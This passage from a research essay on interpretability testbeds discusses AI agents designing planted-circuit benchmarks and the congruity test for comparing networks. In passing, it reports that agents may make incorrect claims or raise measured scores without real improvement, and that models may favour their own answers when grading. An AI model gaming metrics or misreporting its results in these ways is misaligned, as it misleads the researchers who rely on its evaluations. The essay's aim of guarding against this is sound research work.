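If AI systems design architectures faster than people can study them, AI systems may have to build the testbeds too. GPT-4 already wrote some of InterpBench's programs, and agents can describe the components of planted circuits with moderate success. The most obvious risk is that the system that designed an architecture repeats its mistakes in the test. If it overlooks a path through the layer, it will leave that path out of both the answer key and the strict training. A method that also misses the path would then get a perfect score.

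Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove this risk if they are copies of one model. In the search that produced CFDN, separate agents proposed, reviewed and coded the designs, but all of them ran on GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may make incorrect claims or improve the measured scores without improving the model more broadly.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes two precautions that would also apply here. Its benchmark leaves out the IOI circuits because an agent might remember published descriptions of them. It also uses the lower of two models' grades, partly because a language model may favour its own answers. Agents would eventually remember programs from a public testbed too, so some of its programs should stay private.

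Anyone can check much of a planted testbed without trusting whoever built it. For short programs, they can run every swap and compare the results with the program. The completeness check in step 2 also works no matter who made the list. The choice of programs still requires trust, because a system could pick only those that are easy to interpret in its own design. A different group, or at least a different model, should therefore choose them.

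### Comparing a network with a planted reference

Researchers might not need to plant algorithms in every new architecture if they could compare an ordinarily trained network with a transformer that has a planted algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva call two networks interpretively equivalent if they implement the same algorithm. They propose a test for equivalence that doesn't require knowing the algorithm.

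The test first makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then asks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of representations count as close if a linear map can turn each into the other. If the networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network. If the variant is at least as close in s of the comparisons, the score is

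congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Over 100 rounds, the score is 1 if s is 100, 0.7 if s is 130, and 0 if s is 200.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on planted networks. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each program, they made 100 transformers using the technique of Gupta and colleagues. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On IOI, it averaged at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia model families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

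For a new architecture, one could plant several algorithms in transformers as references, train the new network on the task in the ordinary way, and see which reference it matches. This requires neither an alignment map nor strict training in the new architecture. But to make the variants, one must already know which of the new network's components lie outside its circuit. Finding them takes a circuit discovery method, and the testbed was meant to test whether such methods work on the new architecture.

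A low score would also be hard to interpret. These experiments used only transformers, and a recurrent network might run the same algorithm with representations that no linear map can match to a transformer's. The onion representations in small recurrent networks are a likely example. A high score would show that the new network resembles the reference, but not where any variable is in the new network, so it couldn't be used to evaluate a method that claims to find one.

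Before anyone relies on congruity across architectures, it needs a calibration like the one with the six programs, using pairs of networks with different architectures, some with the same program and some with different programs. The programs that can be compiled into both transformers and state-space models would be a natural starting point. To include a design like CFDN, someone would first have to plant at least a few algorithms in it.
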